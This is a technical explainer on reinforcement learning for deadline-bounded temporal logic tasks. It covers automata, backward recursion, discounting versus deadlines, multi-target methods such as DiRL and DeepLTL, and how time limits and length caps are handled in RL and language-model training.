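An automaton reads a run one label at a time. The designer can build it by working out what remains to be done after each label. For example, the robot's task with a very short deadline is ¬stairwell U≤2 dock. If the first label is *dock*, the run satisfies the formula. If it is *stairwell* without *dock*, the run violates it. If it is neither, the rest of the run must satisfy ¬stairwell U≤1 dock. These remaining formulas become the automaton's states, along with two end states, "accepted" and "rejected".

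| What remains | After *dock* | After *stairwell* alone | After neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬stairwell U≤2 dock | accepted | rejected | ¬stairwell U≤1 dock |
| ¬stairwell U≤1 dock | accepted | rejected | ¬stairwell U≤0 dock |
| ¬stairwell U≤0 dock | accepted | rejected | rejected |

The automaton for the 200-step version has 203 states, made up of 201 remaining formulas and two end states. Each label shortens the deadline, so the automaton can never return to an earlier state. Yang and colleagues note that the automaton of any finitary formula has no cycles except at its end states, since a cycle anywhere else would allow a run to continue forever without a verdict. The length of the longest path from the start to an end state is the maximum number of labels needed for a verdict, which is H + 1 here.

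Some formulas need more memory than a countdown. For G≤500 (call → F≤20 answer), the automaton also has to record how long the oldest unanswered call has been waiting, which has up to 21 possible values (no call, or a wait of 0 to 19 steps). Requiring a light to repeat its on-off pattern every 20 steps takes far more memory. The automaton has to store the light's last 20 states, which can form 2²⁰ (over a million) patterns.

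### The product MDP

The product MDP has a state (s, q) for each environment state s and automaton state q. When the robot takes an action, the environment moves to a new state s′ with its usual probability, and the automaton reads the label of s′ and moves to q′. The robot runs the automaton as it moves and chooses actions based on both states, so a policy for the product is a policy with memory for the original environment.

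None of this requires knowing the transition probabilities. A program can simulate the product by sampling the next state from the original environment and then updating the automaton's state. Alur and colleagues call this kind of construction a sampling-based reduction.

It is easy to make an off-by-one error when choosing which state's label the automaton reads at each transition. In the product that Alur and colleagues describe, the automaton reads the label of the state the agent arrives in, so it never reads the label of s0 and misses a robot that starts in a stairwell. In the version by Yang and colleagues, it reads the label of the state the agent is leaving, so it checks sH one transition late. The designer can avoid both problems by having the automaton read the label of s0 before the first action and every later label on arrival.

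The agent receives a reward of 1 on the transition that first enters "accepted". If the label of s0 already determines the verdict, no such transition occurs and there is nothing to learn.

### Working backwards from the deadline

The automaton can track the number of steps left, as in the table above, or the count can be kept separately. Keeping it separate reduces the robot's task from 203 states to the three mentioned earlier ("still going", "docked" and "failed"). For the three common tasks, the current state's labels then provide the rest of the information, and the product doesn't have to be built explicitly.

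Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of success from state s with k steps left. Some states have a fixed value because they settle the verdict, and with no steps left every other state has a known value too:

| Specification | Fixed values, for every k | V_0(s) in all other states |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded reachability, F≤H target | 1 in a target state | 0 |
| Bounded safety, G≤H ¬bad | 0 in a bad state | 1 |
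| Reach-avoid, ¬bad U≤H target | 1 in a target state, 0 in a bad state that is not a target | 0 |

In the other states, all three tasks use the same recursion for k = 1, 2, …, H:

V_k(s) = max over a of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′).

For each action, the computer averages the values of the possible next states with one fewer step left, then stores the action with the highest average. V_H(s0) is the highest achievable probability of satisfying the specification, and the stored actions form a policy that achieves it. For other finitary formulas, (s, q) replaces s, and the fixed values are 1 for "accepted" and 0 for "rejected".

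Hahn and Hartmanns (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, present the reachability version as standard value iteration with a maximum or minimum over actions. The minimum version also covers bounded safety. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) traces the reach-avoid recursion to earlier work that wrote success as a sum of products. The product for step k is 1 if the run first reaches the target at step k without meeting a bad state. At most one term can therefore be 1, which makes the sum equivalent to the single reward on acceptance.

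The recursion gives the exact answer after H rounds, apart from floating-point error. Without a deadline, the same procedure only approaches the answer, and the number of rounds needed to get close depends on the environment.

With a dense table of transition probabilities, each round sums over |S| next states for every state and action, so H rounds take about H·|S|²·|A| operations. For 100 states, 5 actions and H = 200, that is 10 million operations, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second. The worst-case bound for learning the same task was roughly 10¹⁵ samples. On the office floor, each action can lead to at most five squares, so skipping the impossible ones reduces the total to 500,000 operations. Adding an automaton with |Q| states multiplies the number of operations only by |Q|, because its moves are deterministic.

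### Dash or walk

Suppose the robot is one square from the dock, with an open stairwell beside the direct route. It has two actions. "Dash" reaches the dock with probability 0.5 and otherwise drops the robot into the stairwell, where it stays. "Walk" reaches the dock with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was.

With no steps left, the starting square is worth 0. The dock is always worth 1 and the stairwell 0, so dashing is worth 0.5 at any time. Walking is worth 0.3 plus 0.7 times the value of the same square with one fewer step left.

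| Steps left | Dash | Walk | Best value | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 | 0.5 | Dash |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 | 0.65 | Walk |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.755 | 0.755 | Walk |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.755 = 0.8285 | 0.8285 | Walk |

The best policy is to walk until the last step and then dash. A failed walk only uses up a step, and the robot can still dash later. On the last step, the robot has no later chance to preserve, so it risks the dash. The best value with k steps left is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7^(k−1).

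The example also shows why the reward must come only once. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends at the dock. With H = 3, docking at step 1 yields a total of 3, and docking at step 3 yields 1. The best plan for this reward is to walk once and then dash, which yields 1.6 on average, against 1.565 for walking twice before dashing. But walking once before dashing gives only a 0.65 probability of docking in time, compared with 0.755 for walking twice.

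### Why the agent must see the clock

At H = 3, the robot is on the same square before each of its three actions, but the best action changes for the last one. A policy that looks only at the square cannot make this change. Always dashing succeeds with probability 0.5, and always walking succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. Both are below the optimal 0.755. Choosing randomly between the two actions with fixed probabilities doesn't help at H = 3. It helps slightly at H = 2, where dashing with probability 0.46 at each step succeeds with probability 0.54, compared with the optimal 0.65.

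Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, point out that the optimal policy can depend heavily on the horizon, and that in general no single policy is best for every horizon. Here, the best second step is a dash when H = 2 and a walk when H = 3. For a decision maker who knows only that the horizon is long, they propose comparing policies on all sufficiently long horizons. One policy "overtakes" another if its success probability is higher at every horizon from some point on. Always walking overtakes always dashing because its success probability is higher from H = 2 on, starting with 0.51 against 0.5. No policy overtakes always walking, because any policy that might ever dash keeps some chance of failure however long the horizon is. In some environments, however, every policy is overtaken by another.

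The same dependence on time appears in other settings. *On Decidability of Time-bounded Reachability in CTMDPs* (2020) notes that in continuous-time environments, the best policy that ignores time can be strictly worse than the best one that uses it. Hahn and Hartmanns give an example with a budget in place of a deadline. The best policy keeps retrying one action, which can use up budget, until one unit is left, and then switches to another.

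A robot needs to remember only the product state (s, q) and the number of steps left, because two runs that agree on both have the same possible futures.

### A discount factor is not a deadline

A discount factor is another way to make an agent hurry, and most reinforcement learning software already has one. Suppose docking at step k earns γ^k. Always dashing is then worth 0.5γ, and always walking is worth

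0.3γ + 0.3 × 0.7γ² + 0.3 × 0.7²γ³ + … = 0.3γ / (1 − 0.7γ).

The two are equal at γ = 4/7, or about 0.57. Below that, the best policy is to dash at once, which succeeds half the time, even though a robot that keeps walking eventually docks with probability 1. Above it, the best policy is to keep walking. With a deadline of three steps, dashing at once succeeds with probability 0.5 and walking succeeds with probability 0.657.

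No value of γ makes the policy that succeeds with probability 0.755 the only optimal one. After a failed walk, the robot is on the same square and all its future rewards have shrunk by the same factor, so the comparison between dashing and walking is unchanged. More generally, as Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues note, every discounted problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. At exactly γ = 4/7, walking and then dashing is optimal, but so is every other policy, since they all earn 2/7. With a deadline, the comparison can change after a failed walk, because arriving later makes no difference up to step H but counts as failure after that.

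The discounted choice also depends on a probability that the designer may not know. If walking succeeds with probability w instead of 0.3, dashing is better whenever w is below (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this threshold is about 0.0099, so dashing is better if walking succeeds once in 200 attempts. For every w between 0 and 0.5, the deadline policy is to walk until the last step and then dash.

Alur and colleagues show that every discounted reward can fail for reachability without a deadline, even with only four states. For any such reward, including one that depends on the whole history of the run, some transition probabilities make a policy optimal for the reward but not for the specification.

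Jothimurugan and colleagues give the reward of 1 at the deadline, after H steps, if the run has satisfied the specification, instead of giving it on arrival. Discounting then multiplies every success by the same γ^H, so it can't change which policy is best, provided that the agent knows the step count and the state of the automaton. The discounted reward can be very small, though, at about 0.007 for γ = 0.99 and H = 500. Setting γ = 1 is simpler, and it is safe because the total reward over H steps is finite anyway.

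### Learning the table when the probabilities are unknown

Q-learning can fill in the same values from experience. The learner keeps an estimate Q_k(s, q, a) of the best success probability after taking action a in state (s, q) with k steps left. When the action leads to (s′, q′), the learner moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target y:

Q_k(s, q, a) ← (1 − α) · Q_k(s, q, a) + α · y.

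The target is 1 if q′ is "accepted" and 0 if q′ is "rejected". Otherwise, it is the largest Q_{k−1}(s′, q′, a′) over all actions a′. If the automaton includes the deadline, q′ is always an end state when k = 1. If the step count is kept outside the automaton, the learner has to set the final target itself when k = 1. For reachability, that target is 0 if the robot has not arrived.

Suppose the robot has learned that its square is worth 0.5 with one step left. If it walks with two steps left, the update target is 1 in the 30% of attempts that reach the dock and 0.5 in the rest, so the estimate settles around 0.65, as in the exact solution. The estimates become accurate in order of k, because those for k = 1 are averages of successes and failures, those for k = 2 depend on those for k = 1, and so on. In the limit, the whole table converges to the exact values if the learner keeps trying every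 action in every situation and reduces α at a suitable rate, but this is not a PAC guarantee.

The clock makes the table H times larger. For the robot's 100 squares, 5 actions and H = 200, it has 100,000 entries for the state "still going". The learner needn't collect 200 times as much experience, because the floor behaves the same at every step and each observed move can therefore update the estimates for all values of k. The learner can also estimate P from counts of observed moves and run the backward recursion on the estimate. When the table is too large to store, a neural network can replace it, with the number of steps left as one of its inputs.

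### Tools for known models, and their limits

Probabilistic model checkers, such as the widely used PRISM and Storm, do these calculations for models with known probabilities. They first list all the states that the model can reach and then calculate the values. In PRISM, the query for the robot's task is `Pmax=? [ !"stairwell" U<=200 "dock" ]`. Hahn and Hartmanns implemented their algorithms in another model checker, mcsta.

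The recursion for a 200-step deadline also produces the best values for every shorter deadline, so comparing H/2 with H requires no extra computation. Budgets are harder to handle because one action may use three units and another none. The traditional method stores the amount used as part of the state, which can multiply the number of states by the size of the budget and, according to Hahn and Hartmanns, often exhausts the computer's memory. Their algorithms avoid these extra states and also give the answer for every smaller budget. Actions that use none of the budget still require extra work at each budget level, because the agent can take any number of them before it uses the next unit.

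The main limit is the number of states. Four robots on a floor of 100 squares have 100 million joint positions, and storing one eight-byte number for each takes 0.8 gigabytes. A fifth robot raises this to 80 gigabytes, not counting transitions or actions. For a robot arm with six joints, each with an angle and a speed, dividing every quantity into only ten levels gives 10¹² states, and the result would still be exact only for this coarse model of the arm.

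For environments with continuous states, *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) calculates lower and upper bounds on the best success probability instead of an exact value. To handle a deadline, it adds a step counter to both bounds and updates each bound for i steps from the bound for i − 1. With a deadline, the method no longer needs a known set of states from which the target is out of reach, because any run that uses up its steps before reaching the target has a value of 0. The computation can stop at any time, and the remaining error is at most the gap between the two bounds.

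## Reaching several targets before one deadline

A task with several targets can have far more states than a task with one, because a robot may have to remember which targets it has visited. How much it has to remember depends on what "several targets" means. The table gives the possible meanings for a delivery robot that serves two offices, a and b.

| Requirement | Formula | Memory for k targets, besides the clock |
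|---|---|---|
| Visit any one of them | F≤H (a ∨ b) | None |
| Visit all, in any order | F≤H a ∧ F≤H b | Which targets it has visited: up to 2^k subsets |
| Visit all, in a given order | F (a ∧ F b), on a trace of H steps | How many it has reached in order: k + 1 stages |
| Visit each by its own deadline | F≤50 a ∧ F≤200 b | Up to 2^k subsets |
| Visit each with its own probability | P(F≤H a) ≥ 0.3 and P(F≤H b) ≥ 0.6 | Up to 2^k subsets, and possibly a random choice |

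The ordered formula F (a ∧ F b) uses the length of the trace as its deadline, because F≤H (a ∧ F≤H b) would allow up to 2H steps. The formula also accepts a robot that visits b before a, as long as it returns to b after a. If visiting b first is a mistake, for example because a is the stockroom and b is the customer, (¬b U≤H a) ∧ F≤H b rules it out.

When targets have separate deadlines, one step counter is enough as long as every deadline is measured from the start of the run. A deadline such as "reach b within 20 steps of leaving a" needs a second counter.

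With 100 environment states, H = 200 and ten targets, the table of values for the unordered task has 1,024 × 100 × 200 entries, or about 20 million. The ordered task needs only 220,000. With 20 targets, the unordered task needs about 21 billion entries and the ordered task 420,000. The growth for the unordered task is hard to avoid in general, because even without randomness, deciding whether some order of visits meets the deadline is a form of the travelling salesman problem.

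*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kantaros and Wang, 2024) points out that most methods for LTL tasks explore the product MDP at random, so learning also gets slower as the task gets more complex. The paper's method instead directs some exploratory actions toward automaton states that are fewer transitions from acceptance. If the task is to visit ten offices, that distance starts at ten and falls by one with each new office visited.

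### Sharing or splitting the deadline

Suppose the robot must reach a and then b within 40 steps, and has a 0.1 chance of finishing the current leg at each step. It succeeds if at least two of 40 attempts succeed, which has probability

1 − 0.9^40 − 40 · 0.1 · 0.9^39 ≈ 0.92.

If the designer instead allows 20 steps for each leg, both legs have to finish within their own limit, and the probability falls to

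(1 − 0.9^20)² ≈ 0.77.

Under the split, a run that takes 25 steps to reach a and five more to reach b counts as a failure, although it finishes ten steps early. No other fixed split of the 40 steps does better than 20 and 20, and the robot would need 61 steps in total to get back to a success probability of 0.92. The loss grows with the number of legs. With five legs and 100 steps, the robot succeeds with probability 0.98 under a shared deadline and 0.52 with 20 steps per leg.

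This matters for methods that train a separate policy for each leg in episodes of fixed length. A policy trained to reach a within 20 steps is not rewarded for arriving sooner. Suppose one route to a takes exactly 20 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, while another takes five steps and succeeds with probability 0.88. Training on the first leg alone favours the slow route. Over the whole task, the slow route leads to success with probability 0.79 and the fast one with probability 0.86, because the fast route leaves 35 steps for the second leg instead of 20. A leg policy with its own clock may also take a high-risk action at its step 20 because its time is running out, even though the task has 20 steps left.

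The remedy is to use the number of steps left in the whole task as the clock for every leg, and to score each arrival by the probability of completing the remaining legs in time. In this example, arriving at a with n steps left is worth 1 − 0.9^n. The exact backward recursion already does this. A learner that trains the legs separately needs the last leg's values to train the first leg, but needs the first leg's policy to know where the last leg starts. It could train the legs in order, then retrain the earlier ones using the values it measured for the later ones.

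### Trading one target against another

Sometimes no policy can serve two targets equally well, and the owner sets a minimum probability for each. Like a PCTL formula, this requirement applies to the policy as a whole and doesn't require the robot to reach both targets in the same run. For example, a robot that goes only to a in half its runs and only to b in the other half reaches each with probability 0.5 but never reaches both in the same run.

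Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with one decision and three actions:

| Action | Probability of reaching target 1 | Probability of reaching target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the owner requires a probability of at least 0.3 of reaching target 1 and at least 0.6 of reaching target 2. No single action meets both requirements, but a policy that picks action 3 with probability 0.6 and action 2 with probability 0.4 reaches target 1 with probability 0.3 and target 2 with probability 0.62. A policy may therefore have to randomise to meet several requirements, which is never necessary when maximising the probability of satisfying a single finitary specification.

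A pair of probabilities is achievable if some policy meets or exceeds both. The trade-off curve, or Pareto curve, contains the achievable pairs in which neither probability can rise without the other falling. In this example, the curve runs straight from (0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), then straight to (0, 0.8).

A designer might try to find a suitable policy by giving a reward for each target. With a reward of 1 for each, action 3 is best, with an expected total of 1. If the reward for target 2 rises to 2, action 2 is best, with an expected total of 1.6, compared with 1.5 for action 3. Such rewards can make a policy at a corner of the curve the only best one, but no choice of rewards does this for the mixed policy.

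For larger problems, Etessami and colleagues use a linear program, which is solvable in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. Each variable is the expected number of times the policy takes a particular action in a particular state. The constraints require the flow of runs into each state to equal the flow out, and enough of the flow to end at each target. Without a deadline, some of these expected numbers can be infinite, so the method has to prepare the MDP first. Adding a clock to the state avoids this problem, because a run can't visit the same state at the same step twice.

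The curve can have too many corners to list, even with two targets. Etessami and colleagues therefore also compute an approximate curve, a shorter list of achievable probability pairs. For every achievable pair, the list contains a pair whose probabilities, when multiplied by 1 + ε, are both at least as high.

They show that randomised policies without memory are enough for several reachability targets. If a run can continue past a target, this holds only when the state records earlier visits. Suppose a corridor leads to an office and to a vault whose door locks behind the robot. A robot with memory can visit the office first and then the vault, reaching both with certainty. To reach the vault at all, a robot without memory has to choose it with positive probability whenever it is in the corridor, so it sometimes goes there first and misses the office.

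In later work, *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) covers how to compute these curves. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) combines several targets with a condition that must hold on every run.

### DiRL: one policy for each leg

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, train a policy for each leg and use a shortest-path search to choose between routes. Their algorithm, DiRL, takes a task written in SPECTRL and works as follows:

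1. It turns the formula into a graph without cycles. Each vertex after the start is a region that the agent may have to reach, and each edge is a reach-avoid task from one region to the next. A sequence in the formula joins two graphs end to end, a choice gives them a common start, and "ensuring" restricts where the agent may go along the edges.
2. It trains a neural-network policy for each edge that leaves the start, and estimates from sampled runs the probability P(e) that the policy completes edge e.
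3. It gives each edge the cost −log P(e). Costs along a path add up to −log of the product of the probabilities, so the cheapest path has the highest product.
4. It moves to the unprocessed region with the lowest total cost from the start, and trains policies for the edges that leave it. Training starts from the states in which the earlier policies actually arrive.
5. It repeats step 4 until the nearest unprocessed region is a final one, and returns the policies along the cheapest path to it.

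The search follows Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths. In one test environment, an agent in a grid of nine rooms starts at the bottom left. It has to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room, and then the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle. Walls block the direct path from the bottom right to the top right, but the formula contains no information about this.

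Suppose the agent reaches the bottom-right room with probability 0.95, at a cost of 0.05, and the top-left room with probability 0.9, at a cost of 0.11. DiRL processes the bottom-right room first and trains a policy to continue from there, but that policy almost never succeeds. It then processes the top-left room. If the next leg from there succeeds with probability 0.9, the path through that room costs 0.21 and succeeds with probability 0.81.

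The resulting policy satisfies the specification with probability at least equal to this product. The actual probability can be higher, because a run may also satisfy the formula in a way that the product doesn't count. But DiRL doesn't guarantee the best policy. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path when edge weights are fixed, whereas here the weight of an edge depends on where the agent enters the region before it. The final policy also follows one path through the graph, even if another would be better from some of the states along the way. Training requires restarting the agent from states it has reached before, which is easy in a simulator but takes extra runs on a physical robot.

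The main tests used 16 rooms and five tasks of increasing length, from half a segment to four segments. In each segment, the agent had to reach the diagonally opposite corner of a rectangle of rooms by passing through either of the other two corners. DiRL learned good policies for all five tasks, while none of the earlier methods in the comparison could handle more than one segment. The number of training steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph.

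In another test, a robot arm had to approach a block, grasp it, lift it and then carry it to a goal. DiRL learned this and two related tasks, while the earlier methods were ineffective. In their 2025 tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues say that DiRL needed fewer than 400,000 samples on such pick-and-place tasks. The evidence is learning curves from ten training runs per setting for the rooms and five for the arm.

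DiRL divided the time among the edges during training, using episodes of 20 steps per edge in the rooms and 40 for the arm. The assembled policy switches to the next edge as soon as it reaches a target, so later edges can use any steps saved, but the edge policies were not trained to finish quickly. To find the probability of satisfying the specification by a real deadline H, the designer has to run the assembled policy for H steps, because the product of the edge probabilities may underestimate or overestimate it.

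### Entering a region in the wrong place

A policy can complete one leg in a way that makes the next one impossible. Suppose office a has two doors. The robot gets through the near door with probability 0.95, but then drops onto a lower floor that it can't leave. It gets through the far door with probability 0.9, and can then reach b with probability 0.9. Training on the first leg alone favours the near door, so the whole task never succeeds. With the far door, the task succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

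DiRL trains the second leg from the states in which the robot arrives, so it correctly finds a success rate of zero. It can then search for a route that avoids the office, but it trains each edge only once, so it never retrains the robot to use the far door.

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) addresses this by changing the specification. Its program, AutoSpec, finds an edge with a low success rate, samples runs on it, and tries four kinds of refinement in turn. The table lists the two parts of SeqRefine separately and gives the success rates from tests built for each refinement.

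| Refinement | What it changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine, target | Shrinks the target region to the area around states that runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| SeqRefine, safety | Forbids the area around the last states of runs that became unsafe | 30% | 75% |
| AddRefine | Adds a waypoint halfway along successful runs | 20% | 90% |
| PastRefine | Keeps only the part of the starting region from which runs succeeded | 40% | 80% |
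| OrRefine | Adds a detour through another region in the graph | 0% on the direct path | Not given as a number |

PastRefine suits the example of the office with two doors. It narrows the target from the whole office to the part near the far door, and the learner retrains the earlier leg to end there.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. A policy's success rate on the refined task is therefore a lower bound on its success rate on the original. The reverse doesn't hold, because a refinement can exclude good runs along with bad ones. SeqRefine represents regions as convex hulls of sampled states, which include all the points between those states, so a trap between two good entrances can remain in the target region.

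In a 100-room environment with a long task, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from near zero to about 60%. When the walls and targets were placed at random, the rate rose from about 20% to 60%, and average running time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. Each of these success rates is the product of the rates on individual edges, so it can differ from the rate in complete runs. Refinement failed with another learning algorithm, LSTS. LSTS spread its training over all the edges at once, so the later edges had no successful runs for AutoSpec to use.

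### Target sequences the agent has never seen

DiRL has to train new policies when the targets change. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) instead trains one policy that takes as input a list of what to reach and what to avoid at each remaining stage. In each training episode, the agent gets a random list, with a reward of 1 for completing it and −1 for entering something it should avoid. The lists get longer as the agent improves. For a new formula, the program builds an automaton, finds the paths to acceptance, and chooses the one with the highest value according to the agent's learned estimates.

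Because the input includes later targets, the agent can take them into account from the start. If it has to visit a blue zone and then a green one, it can pick the blue zone closer to the green one, even if another blue zone is nearer to the agent.

DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs on each of 16 unseen tasks. Success rates ranged from 7% to 100% for LTL2Action, which encodes the formula itself, and from 0% to 100% for GCRL-LTL, which combines policies for single targets. On one grid task, both DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL always succeeded, but DeepLTL took 9.5 steps on average and GCRL-LTL took 25.6. With a deadline of 15 steps, GCRL-LTL would probably succeed less often than DeepLTL.

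Jackermeier and Abate call these tasks "finite-horizon", but their formulas, like those in SpecRLBench, have no step bounds. The policy does not receive the time as an input, and it is trained on a discounted objective, under which a faster policy can score higher than one that is slightly more likely to succeed. To use the method with a real deadline, a designer would have to add the number of steps left to the policy's input and train with it.

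*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) introduces GenZ-LTL, which goes back to handling one target at a time. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) compare GenZ-LTL with DeepLTL and with StructLTL, their own successor to DeepLTL. They built an environment where all the green zones vanish once the agent enters a purple zone, so an agent that ignores later targets can make its task impossible.

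| Tasks in this environment | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks that need little foresight | 92–100% | 85–96% | 93–99% |
| Three tasks that need foresight | 49–65% | 78–89% | 92–94% |

On the five easier tasks, GenZ-LTL was about as reliable as StructLTL and took fewer steps. Handling one target at a time therefore works well when how the agent reaches one target doesn't affect how it reaches the next. The environment was designed to expose cases where it does, so the results don't measure how often such cases arise in practice.

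StructLTL describes each stage with a short logical formula, such as "a and not c", whereas DeepLTL lists every combination of labels that would satisfy the stage. Using formulas helped with new combinations. After training in a simulated warehouse on conditions that joined at most two facts, StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs on six tasks that joined three, compared with 4% to 78% for DeepLTL. StructLTL also trained only on sequences of one or two stages but had high success rates on sequences of up to 12, with the rate falling as sequences got longer.

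## Training neural-network policies on fixed-horizon tasks

DiRL and DeepLTL use neural networks because a robot's position, speed and sensor readings can take too many values to list in a table. With a table, backward recursion assigns the correct value to the last step and finds successful plans however rare they are. Training a network doesn't guarantee either, so the trainer has to decide how to value the end of an episode and make sure the agent succeeds often enough to learn.

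### Deadlines and training cut-offs

An episode may stop at step 200 because the task is over or because the trainer wants to start a new episode. Pardo and colleagues work out how training should differ between the two cases.

If the deadline belongs to the task, an unfinished run is worth 0 after the last step, and the network needs the number of steps left as an input. Pardo and colleagues supply it as one number scaled from −1 to 1. If the cut-off serves only training, the robot could have carried on. The trainer should then fill in the missing future with the network's own estimate of the last state's value. Using one estimate to update another in this way is known as bootstrapping. After a transition to state s′ with reward r, the update target is

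y = r, if the task ended at s′;
y = r + γV(s′), otherwise, including at a training cut-off.

With a real deadline, running out of steps counts as the end of the task, and V also depends on the steps left.

Suppose the robot chooses once, at the start, between a lift and a corridor. The lift takes it to the dock with probability 0.8 and otherwise breaks down permanently. In the corridor, the robot docks with probability 0.02 at each step, and the episode ends after 50 steps there. Docking earns a reward of 1, and γ = 1. The expected return from the corridor is 1 without the 50-step limit and 1 − 0.98^50, or about 0.64, with it.

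| How the trainer treats step 50 | Corridor's value with 50 steps left | With 1 step left | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the end of the task, with a clock | 0.64 | 0.02 | Lift |
| As the end of the task, without a clock | 0.64 | 0.64 | Lift |
| As a cut-off, with bootstrapping | 1 | 1 | Corridor |

The first row is correct for a real deadline, and the last row is correct for a training cut-off. If the trainer confuses them, the robot either takes the lift under a training cut-off and fails one time in five, when the corridor would never fail, or takes the corridor under a real deadline and succeeds with probability 0.64 instead of 0.8.

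The middle row comes from averaging conflicting targets. An episode in the corridor lasts 31.8 steps on average. The last step has target 1 in the 64% of episodes that reach the dock and target 0 in the 36% that hit the limit. Every other step has the current estimate V as its target. The estimate settles when 31.8V = 0.64 + 30.8V, so V = 0.64 at every step. With one step left, this is more than 30 times the true value.

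Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with bootstrapping in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. For real deadlines, they added a clock to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, which often improved performance across 19 control tasks. Agents without a clock sometimes improved as fast at first but then stalled, because better agents reach the time limit more often and so receive more conflicting targets. The problem was worst at γ = 1, the natural setting for a satisfaction probability. Omitting the clock does little harm if runs rarely reach the limit, if the time can be partly inferred from the observations, or if γ is small.

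Gymnasium separates the two cases with its "terminated" and "truncated" flags. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* recommends bootstrapping unless "terminated" is set. It counts a deadline built into the task as termination and requires the observation to include the remaining time. Older versions of the library had a single "done" flag, which many programmers misread. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, and found that only one handled cut-offs correctly.

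With a fixed-horizon specification, the episode should terminate at step H, but the standard step cap counts as truncation. Training code that follows the usual advice therefore bootstraps at the cap, so an agent meant to satisfy F≤200 goal in Mountain Car also gets credit for reaching the goal after step 200. The user has to set "terminated" at step H and add a clock to the observation. Gymnasium has a wrapper that adds the current step, which is enough if H never changes.

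When an episode is cut off, the next state in the stored data usually belongs to a new episode. Bootstrapping from that state would wrongly assign a value as if the robot were back at its starting square. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for these calculations, therefore requires the caller to supply the value of the true last state separately.

### Language-model answers that reach the cap

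The same choice arises in training with verifiable rewards, when a language model reaches its cap of L tokens before it finishes an answer. The trainer can penalise the unfinished answer as a failure, mask it (leave it out of the update) or raise the cap. If users will also stop the model at L tokens, an unfinished answer is a failure, but if the cap only saves computing time, the model might have answered correctly with more tokens.

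*DAPO* (2025) reports that masking unfinished answers instead of penalising them raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. Other studies found that the benefit depends on the cap. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares the two treatments at four lengths, testing the resulting models with up to 32K tokens (about 32,000):

| Training cap | Effect of masking instead of penalising |
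|---|---|
| 8K tokens | Clear improvement; about 30% of answers exceeded the cap at first |
| 16K | Smaller improvement |
| 24K | Almost no difference |
| 32K | Worse: 70.2 against 71.4 on AIME 2024, and 45.1 against 48.0 on a coding benchmark |

This pattern fits the distinction between deadlines and cut-offs, because only the 32K cap matched the test limit. The paper itself attributes the pattern to fewer answers reaching a longer cap, so that penalties mislead the model less often. It also reports that the penalised model stayed ahead when both models had 64K tokens, which a matching deadline does not explain. The AIME difference at 32K is small given the reported standard deviation of 0.7 for each score, but penalising gave higher scores on all four benchmarks.

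*Part I* (2025), which tests common training techniques on several models, also found that masking helped substantially at 8K tokens but little at 20K. At 20K, more of the unfinished answers were repetitive text that would never have ended, so fewer contained good reasoning for masking to protect.

Masking also removes the incentive to finish. Suppose model A finishes 95% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, while model B finishes 60% and gets 90% of those right. B is more accurate on finished answers, but A satisfies F≤L (ended ∧ accepted) with probability 0.665, compared with 0.54 for B. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training in which about 40% of answers initially hit an 8K cap. With one type of mask, accuracy on finished answers kept rising, but it could rise without the model solving more problems within the cap.

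In code training, *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that masking more of the answers that reached the length cap made answers grow longer faster and become less varied. Masking all of them raised performance quickly, but performance then fell. A selective mask left out a capped answer only if it was not already wrong and did not repeat itself. This was more stable and gave better final results than masking all capped answers or none.

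Masking can also leave too few answers to learn from. These methods usually sample a group of answers to each problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all the scores are equal, the model learns nothing from that group. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which good answers routinely hit the cap. Masking them left too few answers to compare, and learning stopped without an error message. Raising the cap solved the problem.

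An unfinished output can still be useful for training. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) studies outputs that answer several problems in turn. If four outputs contain zero, one, two and one correct answers before the cap, the trainer can still rank them. The paper recommends logging the share of groups of outputs whose rewards differ, because neither the average reward nor the share of cut-off answers shows whether the model has anything to learn from.

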